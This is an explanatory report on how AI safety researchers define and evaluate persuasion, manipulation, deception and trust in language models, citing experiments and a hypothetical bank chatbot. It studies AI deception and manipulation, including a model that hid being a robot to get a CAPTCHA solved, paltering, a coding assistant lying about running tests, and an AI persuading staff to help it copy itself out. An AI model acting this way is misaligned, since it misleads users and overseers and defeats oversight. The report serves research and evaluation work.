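# Persuasion, manipulation, deception and trust as risk categories for advanced AI

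## What persuasion, manipulation, deception and trust mean

Philosophers, psychologists and AI researchers use the concepts of persuasion, manipulation, deception and trust to describe how one party changes what another believes, wants or does. In AI safety, the four serve as risk categories, and developers and governments worried about AI's influence on people have to decide which to test for. The terms have no agreed meanings. For example, some authors treat manipulation as a kind of persuasion, while others treat it as the opposite. Most of the definitions come from older work on how people influence each other and rely on notions such as intent and belief, which are hard to apply to software.

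The systems discussed here are mostly large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Developers train such a model on hundreds of billions of words or more to predict how people use language, then train it further to give responses that people prefer. A company that builds a product on the model usually adds a system prompt, a block of instructions that the model receives before the user's messages. *The Alignment Problem in Context* (2023) explains that a system prompt steers the model without further training and that companies usually keep it hidden. The prompt can matter as much as the model. *AISPA* (2026), a proposal for auditing system prompts, gives the example of a prompt that forbids the model from ever saying that it is an AI. With that instruction, even a model that its developer trained to be honest can mislead every user of the product.

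An evaluation is a systematic test of an AI system, and its evaluation target is the property the testers want to measure. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) defines a system's capabilities as the range of tasks it can perform and how competently it performs them. A propensity is a tendency, such as how often the system attempts persuasion or uses manipulative techniques, whether or not they work.

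A model's capability to manipulate can differ greatly from its propensity to do so. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) counted manipulative cues, such as appeals to fear or false urgency, in conversations about public policy between paid participants and Google's Gemini 3 Pro model. When the system prompt told the model to use such cues, 30.3% of its responses contained at least one. When the prompt gave the model only a covert goal of winning the participant over to one side, and told it not to deceive, the share was 8.8%. The first rate is evidence of what the model can do on request, while the second is closer to a measure of propensity, although the model was still instructed to persuade. In simulated conversations, where a second model played the participant, the two rates were 64.5% and 22.3%, and the rate fell to 1.9% when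 the prompt merely asked the model to help the participant reach a decision. A propensity figure therefore means little without the system prompt used to obtain it. Whether the cues change anyone's mind is a separate quantity, which researchers call efficacy.

### The standard taxonomy

*A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024) sets out the taxonomy most common in AI research, adapted from a scheme that dates from the 1980s. It divides influence into coercion, exploitation and persuasion. Coercion works through "irresistible incentives", such as an imminent threat of bodily harm. Exploitation means taking unjust advantage of someone's circumstances. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (Gabriel, Manzini and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a traveller who meets a man dying of thirst in the desert and charges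 him a very high price for water. Exploitation need not leave its victim worse off, since the man benefits from buying the water. Persuasion influences what someone believes or does in a way they could, at least in theory, resist.

Persuasion divides further into rational persuasion and manipulation, and deception is one kind of manipulation. In *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics*, a review of research on persuasion and deception by language models, Jones and Bergen (2024) use nearly the same categories but add one they call strategic deception. Their wording also differs in ways that matter for testing.

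| Term | El-Sayed and colleagues | Jones and Bergen |
|---|---|---|
| Persuasion | Influence that shapes a belief or action and that the person could in theory resist | Influence that appeals to a person's cognitive or decision-making processes and that the person could in principle resist |
| Rational persuasion | Output likely to lead users to form, reinforce or change beliefs, preferences or behaviour, by giving relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence | Transparent persuasion by reason, evidence and sound argument |
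| Manipulation | Output likely to have that effect by exploiting cognitive biases and mental shortcuts or misrepresenting information, in ways likely to subvert or degrade the user's decision-making | Covert persuasion that exploits vulnerabilities in a person's decision-making |
| Deception | Manipulation that instils false beliefs | Manipulation that induces false beliefs |
| Strategic deception | (no separate term) | Deception that is sensitive to rewards, incentives or instructions |

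El-Sayed and colleagues define manipulation as a property of outputs. A message can be manipulative even if the user ignores it, as long as it was likely to work, so a tester could in principle apply the definition to a transcript. Jones and Bergen define influence as something that happens to a person, so it has to bring about a change. They also make covertness part of manipulation, while El-Sayed and colleagues discuss covertness at length but leave it out of their definition. Philosophers have long argued over which criterion is right.

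Neither definition of deception requires intent to deceive, although ordinary definitions of human deception usually do. Jones and Bergen leave intent out partly because researchers disagree about whether language models can have intentions at all, and partly because an experimenter who sees a model induce a false belief often cannot tell what produced the behaviour. Their third reason is that models regularly make false statements that nobody asked for, usually called hallucinations, and these can also do damage by polluting the sources that people rely on for information. The resulting category is much wider than the everyday one, and Jones and Bergen concede that accidental falsehoods arguably belong outside the taxonomy altogether. They use a separate term, strategic deception, for a system that can give the true answer but gives the false one when something rewards or instructs it to.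 An incident from OpenAI's testing in 2023 comes close to this narrower sense. A model that needed a person to solve a CAPTCHA, the puzzle that websites use to keep out bots, led that person to think it was a human with impaired vision. According to Gabriel and colleagues, the model had first reasoned that it should not reveal that it was a robot.

Google DeepMind's later work reintroduces intent into the definitions. Akbulut and colleagues, two of whom co-wrote the 2024 taxonomy, describe manipulation as "deliberately" circumventing a person's capacity to reason and deception as deliberately causing false beliefs. However, their test counts cues in the model's text regardless of intent.

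El-Sayed and colleagues admit that the boundary between rational persuasion and manipulation is "hard to sustain in practice". They give the example of a fitness coach who cites the proven health benefits of exercise while also shaming the client about their body. Gabriel and colleagues offer the same five modes of influence (rational persuasion, manipulation, deception, coercion and exploitation) as useful distinctions rather than a definitive taxonomy. They note that some philosophers treat manipulation as a special case of deception, rather than the reverse.

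Nudging is hard to place among these categories. The economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein use the word for a deliberate change to the setting in which people choose, or "choice architecture", that steers their choice but leaves every option open. An employer who enrols staff in a pension plan unless they opt out is nudging them. Unlike persuasion, which gives people something to think about, nudging rearranges what they choose from. Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, hold that some nudges are manipulative and others are not. A nutrition label invites shoppers to reflect. A cafeteria that puts the healthy food at eye level relies on customers not noticing, which they consider plausibly manipulative, though perhaps justified. Akbulut and colleagues treat nudging as related to manipulation but distinct from it, while the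 2024 taxonomy paper lists changes to the choice environment among the mechanisms of AI persuasion. With a chatbot, nudging is harder to distinguish from persuasion, because the text is the choice environment. A model that lists three options and puts one of them first has both arranged the choice and commented on it.

### Narrower and wider uses of "persuasion"

Susser and colleagues use "persuasion" only for rational persuasion, which means offering someone reasons that they can think about and evaluate. They distinguish manipulation from both persuasion and coercion by whether the influence is hidden. People usually know when they are being persuaded or coerced, but they discover manipulation only afterwards, if ever. Under this definition, a manipulative message is not persuasive, and "harmful persuasion" is close to a contradiction.

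Some writers use "persuasion" for every form of influence, including force and threats. Machine learning research sometimes does the same. *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026) lists persuasion strategies, labeling 31 "aligned" and 11 "misaligned". The list includes threats, false information and making someone dependent so that they are easier to control. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026), on exposing manipulative tactics in language models, instead describes manipulation and persuasion as overlapping, with neither containing the other.

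El-Sayed and colleagues and Jones and Bergen use "persuasion" in a sense between the broadest and narrowest, which this report adopts from here on: influence that the target can in principle resist, whether rational or manipulative. Jones and Bergen argue that researchers need a word broader than rational persuasion and narrower than influence, especially for experiments in which a person or a model is told to change another's opinion and uses both good arguments and tricks. They add that there may be no clear line between the two, and that most of the literature on AI persuasion already uses the word this way, so a narrower usage would make its results harder to report. One drawback is that "persuasive" is mild praise in everyday English, so readers have to remember that calling a model highly persuasive leaves open whether it argued well or used tricks.

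### Trust

Trust has no branch of its own in the taxonomy because it is a state of the recipient rather than something a system does. To trust a source is to be willing to rely on it without checking it. El-Sayed and colleagues adopt a similar definition, a "willingness to depend" on another party despite the possibility of bad consequences.

An AI system can behave in ways that build trust. El-Sayed and colleagues list politeness, flattery, mirroring the user's emotions, appearing to share interests, and agreeing with the user whether or not the user is right. Trust can make both sound arguments and tricks more effective, so they treat trust and rapport as a mechanism of persuasion and rate its inherent risk as intermediate, below that of deception. Gabriel and colleagues cite studies in which listeners more readily believed people who seemed trustworthy and expert. They extend this finding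 to AI assistants only on the assumption that the same mechanism operates there. It is disputed whether trust and deception belong under the heading of persuasion.

### One chatbot, six ways to sell a fund

Suppose a bank puts a chatbot on its website, with a system prompt instructing it to move customers into a high-risk investment fund. The bank offers two funds, which Akbulut and colleagues invented for a finance experiment with British and American participants. The stable fund might gain around 8% in a good year and lose around 2% in a bad one. The risky fund might gain or lose 25% or more. A customer with $1,000 asks which to choose.

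| Case | What the chatbot does | Usual classification |
|---|---|---|
| (a) | Gives the gains, losses and fees of both funds, discloses that the bank prefers the risky one, and argues that a customer who will not need the money for twenty years can ride out bad years | Rational persuasion |
| (b) | Mentions the possible 25% gain and other true points in the fund's favour, and omits the possible loss | Unclear |
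| (c) | Warns that everyone the customer's age is already in and that the chance is slipping away | Manipulation |
| (d) | States that the fund returned 40% last year, a figure with no basis | Deception, and so manipulation |
| (e) | Recommends the fund in one friendly line, without reasons, after months of daily conversation | Unclear; it depends on how the trust arose |
| (f) | Announces that the bank will close the customer's account unless the customer invests | Coercion, if the threat leaves no acceptable alternative |

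Even case (a) counts as rational persuasion only under certain conditions. If the chatbot gave the same facts in technical language that the customer could not follow, El-Sayed and colleagues would see it as veering into manipulation disguised as reasoning. The disclosure of the bank's interest also matters, because Gabriel and colleagues hold that openness makes for rational persuasion only when it is full and not selective.

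Case (b) is the hardest of the six, and probably the most common in real selling. Everything the chatbot says is true, but it leaves out relevant facts. Jones and Bergen give the selective use of facts to support a case as their example of influence where no clear line can be drawn. El-Sayed and colleagues list cherry-picking under the choice environment, because it draws attention away from facts that may matter more. One could also argue that a partial picture misrepresents information, which would satisfy their definition of manipulation. If the customer concludes that the fund hardly ever loses money, the chatbot has induced a false belief, and the case looks like deception. Tests do not necessarily treat such omissions as manipulation or deception. In the experiments of Akbulut and colleagues, all participants received one-sided information, including the comparison group, who read cards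 instead of talking to a model, and omission is not among the eight manipulative cues that the researchers counted.

Case (c) would involve at least one of those cues, pressure to conform, and perhaps a second, false urgency or scarcity. The second would not apply if the fund really does close to new investors on Friday, because the deadline would then be a relevant fact that a fair adviser would mention. Appealing to emotion does not by itself make the pitch manipulative either. El-Sayed and colleagues accept that sound deliberation can take feelings into account, and the cue that Akbulut and colleagues call an appeal to fear requires exaggerated or fabricated dangers. If the customer sees through the sales pitch, those who think manipulation must be hidden may doubt that the pitch is manipulative.

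In case (d), the classification is firm but the cause is uncertain. The model may have made up the 40% because of its instruction to sell, or it may have produced a plausible number, as language models sometimes do. Jones and Bergen call both deception, provided that the customer believes the figure. To find out whether the deception is strategic, a tester could repeat the question with a neutral system prompt. If the false return reliably disappears with the incentive, the model was selecting the falsehood. If the same error appears with both prompts, it was probably a hallucination. An assurance that the customer will double their money is slightly different, since it concerns the future and nobody can yet call it untrue. Akbulut and colleagues classify it as a false promise if the chatbot cannot ensure the result and the result is highly unlikely.

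Case (e) shows why trust needs separate treatment. The recommendation is a single sentence with no trick in it, so a tester who read only that sentence would find nothing to mark. Its influence comes from earlier conversations. The chatbot may have answered the customer's questions about money correctly for half a year, in which case relying on it is fairly reasonable, although the customer still has no reasons to inspect. Or it may have flattered the customer and professed affection. El-Sayed and colleagues argue that such rapport always carries a risk of deceiving users about what they are dealing with, because AI systems have no emotions and cannot form bonds.

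Case (f) is hard to place in the taxonomy. Coercion is a separate branch from persuasion, but El-Sayed and colleagues list threats among the manipulative strategies, which are a kind of persuasion. One way to reconcile the two is to ask whether the customer can resist the threat. It may leave no real choice to a customer whose wages and rent pass through the account and who cannot open another, while a customer who can switch banks in ten minutes would find it unpleasant but resistible. Gabriel and colleagues acknowledge that "irresistible" is vague and that incentives in the middle of the range fit neither category. A resistible threat is still an odd sort of manipulation, because it is made openly and the customer can weigh it like any other disadvantage. If the chatbot has no power to close accounts, the threat is also a deception.

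None of these classifications depends on how the investment turns out. The 2024 taxonomy paper separates process harm, the wrong done by the way someone is influenced, from outcome harm, the damage that follows from the changed belief or action. If the chatbot frightens a customer into buying a fund, the customer has suffered a process harm, whether the fund is risky or stable and even if it does well. Outcome harm can also occur without process harm. The customer in case (a) may hear only relevant facts and sound reasons and still lose a quarter of the money in a year.

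The six do not include exploitation. Gabriel and colleagues cite the example of an online casino that uses betting patterns to identify likely gambling addicts and offers them a free bet just as they move the cursor to leave. The bank's chatbot would be exploiting customers if it inferred from their messages that they were desperate to clear a debt and reserved its hardest selling for them, even if each of its messages on its own belonged under (a).

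## The claim that persuasion is the broader category

Some researchers who test AI systems for influence choose to measure persuasion because they think the other categories fall inside it. *ElecTwit* (Bao, 2026), a study of language models on a simulated social network, says persuasion provides "a more overarching view" than trust or deception, which can count as a subset of it. The wording leaves it unclear whether trust is also meant to be a subset. The paper does not argue for the claim, and elsewhere it lists trust, deception, reputation and persuasion side by side as things the simulation could test. But the assumption is common. *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation* (2026) also uses persuasion as an umbrella term for rational persuasion and manipulation, and gives deception as an example of manipulation.

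### The ElecTwit experiment

ElecTwit simulates an election on X (formerly Twitter) in which all the participants are language models. In each run, 16 voters and two candidates read the same feed, write messages of at most 280 characters and like one another's messages. A simulated day has nine rounds, one for each hour from 9 am to 5 pm, and ends with a poll in which the agents may vote or abstain. Another agent, the "eventor", writes the news, and on days 4 and 8 it produces a scandal about the leading candidate. The agents keep diaries to carry memories from one day to the next.

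Each agent has a random profile of scores from −100 to 100 on six political topics and five personality traits. Bao required the two candidates to have nearly opposite profiles, because similar candidates would have given the simulation little to develop. Eight models played the voters, and three of them (GPT-4.1 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude 3.5 Haiku) also played the candidates. All eight are far weaker than the leading models of late 2026.

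After the runs, a separate language model tagged each post and reply with any of 25 persuasion techniques it seemed to contain. The agents had no incentive to use these techniques in particular. The list comes from *Among Them* (Idziejczak and colleagues, 2025), in which models played a version of Among Us, a game where a hidden impostor tries to escape the other players' suspicion. The list includes both honest and dishonest techniques. "Appeal to Logic" means using facts, evidence or reasoning, "Lying" means stating falsehoods, and "Gaslighting" means making others doubt what they saw or did. *Among Them* calls the 25 items persuasion techniques in some places and deception strategies in others. Trust is not one of the items and appears only in their definitions, for example as something that flattery can build.

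The 11 runs produced 73,877 interactions (6,692 posts, 36,345 comments and 30,840 likes). The tagger assigned 125,254 tags, or about three for every post or comment. "Appeal to Credibility" was the most common, with 18,126 tags, and the rest of the top five were appeals to logic, appeals to emotion, vagueness and distraction. Gemini 2.5 Flash received the most tags and Grok 3 Mini the fewest, but Bao warns that a high total mostly reflects how much a model posted. In the six runs that varied the candidates' models, Gemini won all four of its elections, GPT-4.1 mini won two of four and Claude 3.5 Haiku won none. With so few elections, these results could be due to chance.

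Bao describes the tagging as an evaluation of "persuasive efficacy", but a tag records an attempt to persuade, whether or not it succeeds. The agents voted, but the analysis does not connect changes in their votes to the messages they had read. ElecTwit's counts are closer to a measure of propensity, which can be a poor guide to success. In the 640 games that Idziejczak and colleagues ran, players who used more tagged phrases won less often, though the correlation was weak (−0.237) and may arise partly because players under suspicion have to explain themselves more.

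### Three meanings of "broader"

The argument for testing persuasion rests on the standard taxonomy, and it has four steps:

1. To deceive people is to manipulate them, by giving them a false belief.
2. To manipulate people is to persuade them, in the wide sense that covers tricks as well as reasons.
3. Therefore every deception is also a case of persuasion.
4. Therefore a test of persuasion covers deception and manipulation, and honest argument besides.

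Step 3 follows from steps 1 and 2. Step 4 does not follow from step 3, because the first three steps are about concepts and step 4 is about tests. Similarly, every burglary is a crime, but a city's crime rate can fall in a year when burglaries double.

People who call persuasion "broader" than deception may be making any of three claims. They may mean that all deception is a kind of persuasion, that a persuasion test will reveal deception where it occurs, or that persuasion can hurt people in more ways than deception can, so an assessment confined to lies would miss some dangers. Evidence for one of these claims is not automatically evidence for the others.

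### Whether a persuasion test detects deception

In a typical persuasion experiment, researchers ask people for their opinion, have them read a message or talk to a model, and then ask again. The score is the change in opinion, which doesn't measure whether the model told the truth. There are four possible cases, since the model may or may not tell the truth and may or may not change people's opinions.

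| | The person's belief changes | The person's belief does not change |
|---|---|---|
| **The message is deceptive** | A lie that works: high score, with nothing to mark it as a lie | A lie that fails: score of zero |
| **The message is honest** | A good argument that works: high score | A good argument that fails: score of zero |

A persuasion score measures whether the AI changed people's minds, but a test for deception has to detect attempts to deceive whether or not they succeed. Suppose the bank's chatbot invents a 40% return, and the customer looks up the fund's record and keeps the money where it is. The chatbot has lied, but its persuasion score is zero. A second chatbot that explains both funds fairly and persuades the customer to choose the risky one scores high, so a ranking by persuasion would place it above the one that lied. An average score can even miss a lie that convinces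 half the participants if it repels the other half, because the two effects may cancel out.

The failed lie does not refute the claim that persuasion is the broader concept. Jones and Bergen's definitions require a change in the person, so a lie that nobody believes is only an attempt at persuasion or deception. But a tester has good reason to care about attempts, because the next customer may be less careful than the one who checked the record.

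Even researchers studying manipulation have trouble isolating its effects. Akbulut and colleagues call their measure of belief and behaviour change "persuasive" rather than "manipulative" efficacy because participants may have responded to the manipulative parts of a conversation, the honest parts, or both.

There is some evidence that high persuasion scores and falsehood tend to go together, so a high score could be a warning sign. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI models, found that the techniques that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate. But the researchers could find this only by checking the models' accuracy as well as the participants' opinions, because persuasion scores don't distinguish true statements from false ones.

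ElecTwit avoids the problem of the failed lie because its tagger counts attempts whether or not anyone believes them. *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation* notes that other persuasion tests also measure attempts rather than success. But an appeal to logic and a lie each add one to ElecTwit's total, so anyone studying deception has to look at the list's separate entries for it. The broad category is useful here to the extent that the researcher also records the narrow ones.

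The tagger must also be able to tell which claims are false. The Among Us games kept a record of where each player had been. ElecTwit has much less to check claims against, because Bao let the eventor decide whether its news was true or fake. The paper describes some messages as mostly false but with a "kernel of truth", including one that condemns a hardware store for tripling its prices in a crisis. The tagger cannot tell from the text alone whether the agent was lying or repeating in good faith a false story it had read in the news.

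Finally, a test can detect a behaviour only if it gives the model occasion to show it. Writing one essay in favour of a tax gives a model no reason to misreport its own actions or abilities. Even if the essay is honest, the tester learns little about whether the model deceives people when the truth is awkward for it.

### Whether every deception is manipulation

The claim about concepts depends on step 1, which philosophers dispute. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised 2026) sorts most definitions of manipulation into three families: influence that bypasses reason, trickery and pressure. Some trickery accounts support step 1. The philosopher Robert Noggle holds that manipulators try to give their targets something faulty, such as a false belief, an inappropriate emotion or attention to the wrong thing. Deception is then the kind of manipulation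 in which the faulty thing is a belief. Pressure accounts don't support step 1, because a lie need not put pressure on anyone.

If manipulation means bypassing reason, lies are a problem for step 1. Suppose the chatbot shows a customer a forged record of the fund's ten-year returns. The customer compares it with other funds, allows for the fees, considers when the money will be needed and decides to buy. The reasoning is sound apart from the false premise. The forgery succeeds because the customer reasons well, and it would not have affected someone who ignored evidence and bought on a whim. *AI Deception* (2025), a survey of the field, includes this in its formal definition, in which the deceived party acts rationally on objectively false beliefs and the deceiver benefits.

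El-Sayed and colleagues count such lies as manipulation because their definition lists misrepresenting information as an alternative to exploiting biases. This is reasonable, since false evidence degrades a decision even when the person reasons faultlessly, but it stretches the idea of bypassing someone's reasoning to include corrupting the information they reason from. *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation* (2025) finds bypassing reason an unreliable criterion for manipulation. Peer pressure and charm can be manipulative without seeming to bypass reason. People also usually accept what others tell them without consciously reasoning about it, and ordinary testimony is hardly manipulation.

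The most direct objection to step 1 comes from the philosopher Shlomo Cohen. In *Are All Deceptions Manipulative or All Manipulations Deceptive?* (2023), he argues that deception and manipulation only partly overlap, and offers three kinds of deception that are not manipulation.

A minority of philosophers think people can deceive without meaning to. If they are right and manipulation must be intentional, accidental deception is not manipulation. Cohen does not rely on this argument because most philosophers think deception requires intent. The argument is stronger for AI, where definitions such as Jones and Bergen's leave out intent.

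Cohen's second example is Larry, who answers people's questions with beautiful made-up stories. Larry knows they expect the truth, so he is deceiving them. But he lies because he enjoys making things up, and he does not care what effect his stories have. Since manipulation involves trying to influence someone, Cohen concludes that Larry is not a manipulator.

In the third example, a man called Smith, who woke up in a bad mood, is waiting at a traffic light when a passer-by asks whether the street leads to the market. Smith wants only to be left alone and knows that a truthful answer might lead to another question, so he says "No clue!" Unlike Larry, Smith does want the listener to believe something false, but he does not play on the passer-by's psychology or draw them into a scheme.

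Neither story settles the matter. Someone who thinks deceiving requires intending to create a false belief can say that Larry is a fantasist, not a deceiver. The Smith case relies on an intuition about the word "manipulation", and a critic could answer that Smith does steer the passer-by away. Under Noggle's account, the false belief alone would also be enough for manipulation. Still, the examples show that step 1 is a choice of definition, and that a reasonable person could choose differently.

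How much this matters for testing AI depends on whether the definitions require intent. If they do not, Larry's and Smith's lies both count as persuasion in the wide sense, since each gives a listener a belief that the listener could have resisted. Deception would then be a kind of persuasion even when it is not manipulation, and persuasion would need a third branch beside rational persuasion and manipulation. But a chatbot that gets the date of a battle wrong would also have persuaded its user, and nobody designs persuasion tests to find such errors. If the definitions do require intent to influence, they exclude both these errors and Larry's lies.

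A coding assistant could tell a lie much like Smith's. If a programmer asked whether it had run the tests, it might say yes when it had not. The lie would end an awkward line of questioning rather than promote a product or policy. A persuasion experiment fixes a proposition in advance and measures how far people move towards it, so it would miss a false statement about the system's own conduct unless the testers had thought to ask about that. For anyone worried that AI systems will hide things from the people overseeing them, this is probably the most serious gap in a persuasion test.

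Trust is not a kind of persuasion, because it is a state of the person influenced rather than a way of influencing them. In *CONSCIENTIA*, Sinha, Das and colleagues (2026) simulated agents finding their way around New York while adversaries tried to divert them past billboards. They measured trust by how often the travellers followed helpful advice from one another, and the adversaries did the persuading. In some ElecTwit runs, voters refused to rely on candidates' promises and demanded them in writing, with the slogan "no ink, no vote". This was a dispute about trust, but the 25 tags describe only the speaker's techniques.

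### Whether persuasion covers more routes to harm

The claim about harm is the strongest of the three. A chatbot could pass a test for lies and still talk customers into a ruinous investment with true but one-sided facts, or make them feel guilty for hesitating. Cohen (2017), in *Manipulation and Deception*, describes manipulations that cause false beliefs without being deceptive. All of these count as persuasion in the wide sense.

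Experiments suggest that the gap is large. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, reports that models that included more facts in their answers changed more minds, while tailoring the answers to each person's attitudes and background made little difference. If facts are what persuades people, much of AI's influence could come from statements that a fact-checker would approve.

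The harm may also come later, from what a person is persuaded to do. Gausen (2025), in *Measuring AI Systems' Ability to Influence Humans*, a talk on the AI Security Institute's research, calls influence "foundational" to other AI risks. For example, an AI system trying to copy itself out of its developer's computers might first have to convince an employee to do something, and the result would be the same whether it used a lie or a good argument.

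Persuasion is still not the broadest category of influence. Coercion and exploitation fall outside it, at least in the standard taxonomy. So do some emotional effects, such as an unhealthy attachment to a chatbot that doesn't change the user's opinions. Because persuasion is a broad category, it also includes more influence that is harmless or good. Simon mentions systems that draw people away from conspiracy theories or help them quit smoking, and both would score well on a persuasion test. A high score is therefore evidence that a model can change minds, but it doesn't establish whether that ability should be reduced.

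### Rival schemes

*Inter-Agent Influence* (Smith, Guo and colleagues, 2026), a study of how AI agents influence one another, classifies persuasion in two ways. Its literature review calls persuasion "the most general construct", meaning the capacity to shape opinions, attitudes and behaviour through communication. El-Sayed and colleagues apply the same phrase to influence. The experiments, however, treat persuasion, deception and coercion as three separate kinds of influence. An agent persuades by offering arguments or framings without lies or threats, deceives by changing the facts that the target reasons from, and coerces by making threats and imposing penalties.

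The study separated persuasion from deception for two reasons. First, researchers usually sort influence on humans by how covert it is and how much control it leaves the person, but it is unclear what awareness or autonomy would mean for an AI agent. The effect on the agent's decision is easier to specify. Second, deception requires skills such as working out what the target cannot check and keeping a false story consistent, so a persuasive agent that lacks these skills poses a different risk from one that has them. The separation was hard to maintain in practice. The instructions for persuasion forbade fabrication, but in the three settings where one agent needed another's approval, 57% of the persuasion conversations contained a false claim.

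Akbulut and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, keep persuasion as the broader concept but evaluate models for harmful manipulation. They hold that manipulation always does process harm, so it counts against a model even if nobody changes their mind. Developers can also observe a model's behaviour before release, when its effects on real users are still unknown. Targeting manipulation avoids treating honest argument as suspect, but it leaves harm from rational persuasion untested, a question they expressly set aside.

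The UK government's testers start from influence. In the AI Security Institute's *Our Research Agenda*, the heading "Human Influence" covers the use of AI to manipulate, persuade, deceive or imperceptibly influence people. Gausen defines influence as convincing people to do, believe or feel something they otherwise would not have, and divides it into three capabilities:

- **Deception** is the capability to misinform a user deliberately and strategically.
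- **Persuasion** is the capability to convince users directly to adopt beliefs or take actions.
- **Relationship-seeking** is the capability to produce outputs that encourage users to treat the system as a social partner, for instance by mirroring their emotions.

Deception, persuasion and relationship-seeking often occur together. A system may lie to win someone over, or use the rapport it has built to persuade more effectively. The best reason for separating them is that they need different experiments. For deception, the Institute had 16,000 people play games in which they gained by withholding information from their conversation partner if it was an AI. For persuasion, it studied 77,000 people talking with various models. For relationship-seeking, it followed 3,500 people for a month, with models it had adjusted to seek a relationship more or less strongly. The participants came to want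 AI companionship more while enjoying it less, a change that could not have been found by asking for their opinions on a political issue before and after one conversation.

The boundaries between these categories are still unclear. Success in the deception games meant getting a person to reveal a secret, which is an action, so the games arguably tested persuasion by deceit. Gausen's definition of persuasion leaves open whether it has to be honest.

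Simon, who studies the social effects of AI at Oxford, treats persuasion and manipulation as opposites. Persuasion gives people reasons they can inspect and reject, while manipulation deceives them instead. This distinction fits the ordinary sense of the words. It also avoids classing persuasion as a hazard, which would be hard for a safety programme to defend, because democratic politics, teaching and medicine all depend on people changing one another's minds with reasons.

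Simon's distinction is hard to apply to the experiments. Simon cites the AI Security Institute's study as evidence of how well AI persuades, but the Institute reports that the most persuasive techniques also reduced accuracy. Some of the measured effect probably came from false statements, which would be hard to count as persuasion under Simon's definition. The scheme also has no obvious place for a guilt trip, which neither deceives anyone nor offers a good reason.

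The table shows how each scheme would classify the chatbot's false statement that the fund returned 40% last year.

| Scheme | Arrangement of the concepts | The invented 40% return | Best reason for the scheme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bao | Persuasion includes deception, and perhaps trust | Persuasion | One survey of techniques can pick up tricks that a test for lies would miss |
| Smith and colleagues, in their experiments | Influence divides into persuasion, deception and coercion | Deception, and not persuasion | Each works on a different part of the decision and takes different skills |
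| Akbulut and colleagues | Persuasion includes manipulation, which includes deception; manipulation is the target | Manipulation, if deliberate | Manipulation is wrong even when it fails, and testers can observe it before release |
| Gausen | Influence divides into deception, persuasion and relationship-seeking | Deception, if strategic | Each needs its own kind of experiment |
| Simon | Persuasion and manipulation are opposites | Manipulation, and not persuasion | Honest argument is legitimate and should not count as a risk in itself |

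Because of these differences, researchers cannot apply a figure for "persuasion" from one scheme to another. If an agent lies during a persuasion run, Smith and colleagues exclude the run from one of their two main estimates, whereas ElecTwit's tagger would add the lie to the total if it detected it.

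## Changing minds without saying anything false

The bank's chatbot could push the risky fund using only true statements. This possibility is the strongest reason to look beyond deception when testing AI systems. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, use "paltering" to mean the strategic use of truthful statements to create false impressions. A man selling a car with a failing engine palters if a buyer asks about the engine and he answers that it started first time this morning.

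Successful paltering is deception under the standard taxonomy, because the buyer ends up with a false belief. But a tester who checks statements one at a time will miss it. A well-known example from economics shows that selected true statements can also steer people without giving them any false belief.

### Six routes

In *JANUS*, Giannouris, Kabir and Ananiadou (2026) measured how language models slant a fixed set of facts. They wrote 160 scenarios in which an institution wants something from a person, such as a bank that wants a customer to invest. Each scenario came with six facts, all true by stipulation, of which three favoured the institution's aim and three weighed against it. Twelve models (counting some twice because they were tested with and without extended reasoning) summarised the facts under two system prompts. One was neutral, and the other gave the model a role in the institution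 and an objective, such as increasing enrolment. The second prompt didn't specify how to pursue the objective, so a model could have recommended the product openly and still presented the facts evenly. They measured slant as the difference between the two summaries.

The most obvious route is selection, or choosing which facts a person gets. *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (2026) lists several kinds, including cherry-picking the studies that support one side, dwelling on a policy's costs while ignoring its benefits, and presenting the most extreme people in a group as typical. Having the full source to hand may not be enough to catch it. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) describes models that quoted fragments of a passage to support a wrong answer, which made the error hard to spot even for evaluators who could check the passage. (RLHF,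 reinforcement learning from human feedback, is training on people's ratings of a model's answers.)

Omission means leaving out a fact that would change the meaning of the rest. *Can LLMs Persuade Humans with Deception?* (Yeo, Jin and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model asked whether shops should be allowed to sell cultured meat. The model cited a study to claim an 82–87% cut in greenhouse gas emissions, but did not mention that such cuts are not yet technically feasible.

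In JANUS, the models hardly ever left facts out. The worst, Llama 3.1 8B, dropped the equivalent of one unfavourable fact in every eleven scenarios, and GPT-5.4 showed no net change. This may be due more to the task than to the models, because six short facts fit easily into a summary. In an open conversation, a model has to leave out nearly everything it could say.

The models used framing more than any other method. Framing changes how a fact sounds without changing the fact, as when a maximum cost of $8,900 becomes "just $8,900". All twelve models framed the facts more favourably when they had an objective. The smallest shift was equivalent to changing about one in seven mentions of a fact from neutral to favourable wording. The largest, by DeepSeek v4 with extended reasoning, was equivalent to changing nearly one in three.

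Every model also changed the order of the facts. The researchers paired each favourable fact with each unfavourable one and noted which came first. When the prompt included an objective, the share of pairs in which the favourable fact came first rose by between 4 and 17 percentage points. Changes in emphasis, the amount of text each side gets, varied more between models. Llama 3.1 8B moved about 7% of its text from the unfavourable facts to the favourable ones, GPT-5.4 barely changed, and DeepSeek v4 without extended reasoning gave the unfavourable facts slightly more room.

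JANUS measures texts, not their effect on readers, so it doesn't show whether slants of this size change decisions. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) offers some evidence that paltering does. It estimated how much each of four habits (empty rhetoric, weasel words, paltering and unverified claims) harmed the decisions of people who had consulted an AI assistant. Before the assistant was trained on human feedback, paltering and unverified claims did similar harm. After the training, the estimated harm from paltering rose from 0.49 to 0.89 on the study's scale, making it the most harmful of the four.

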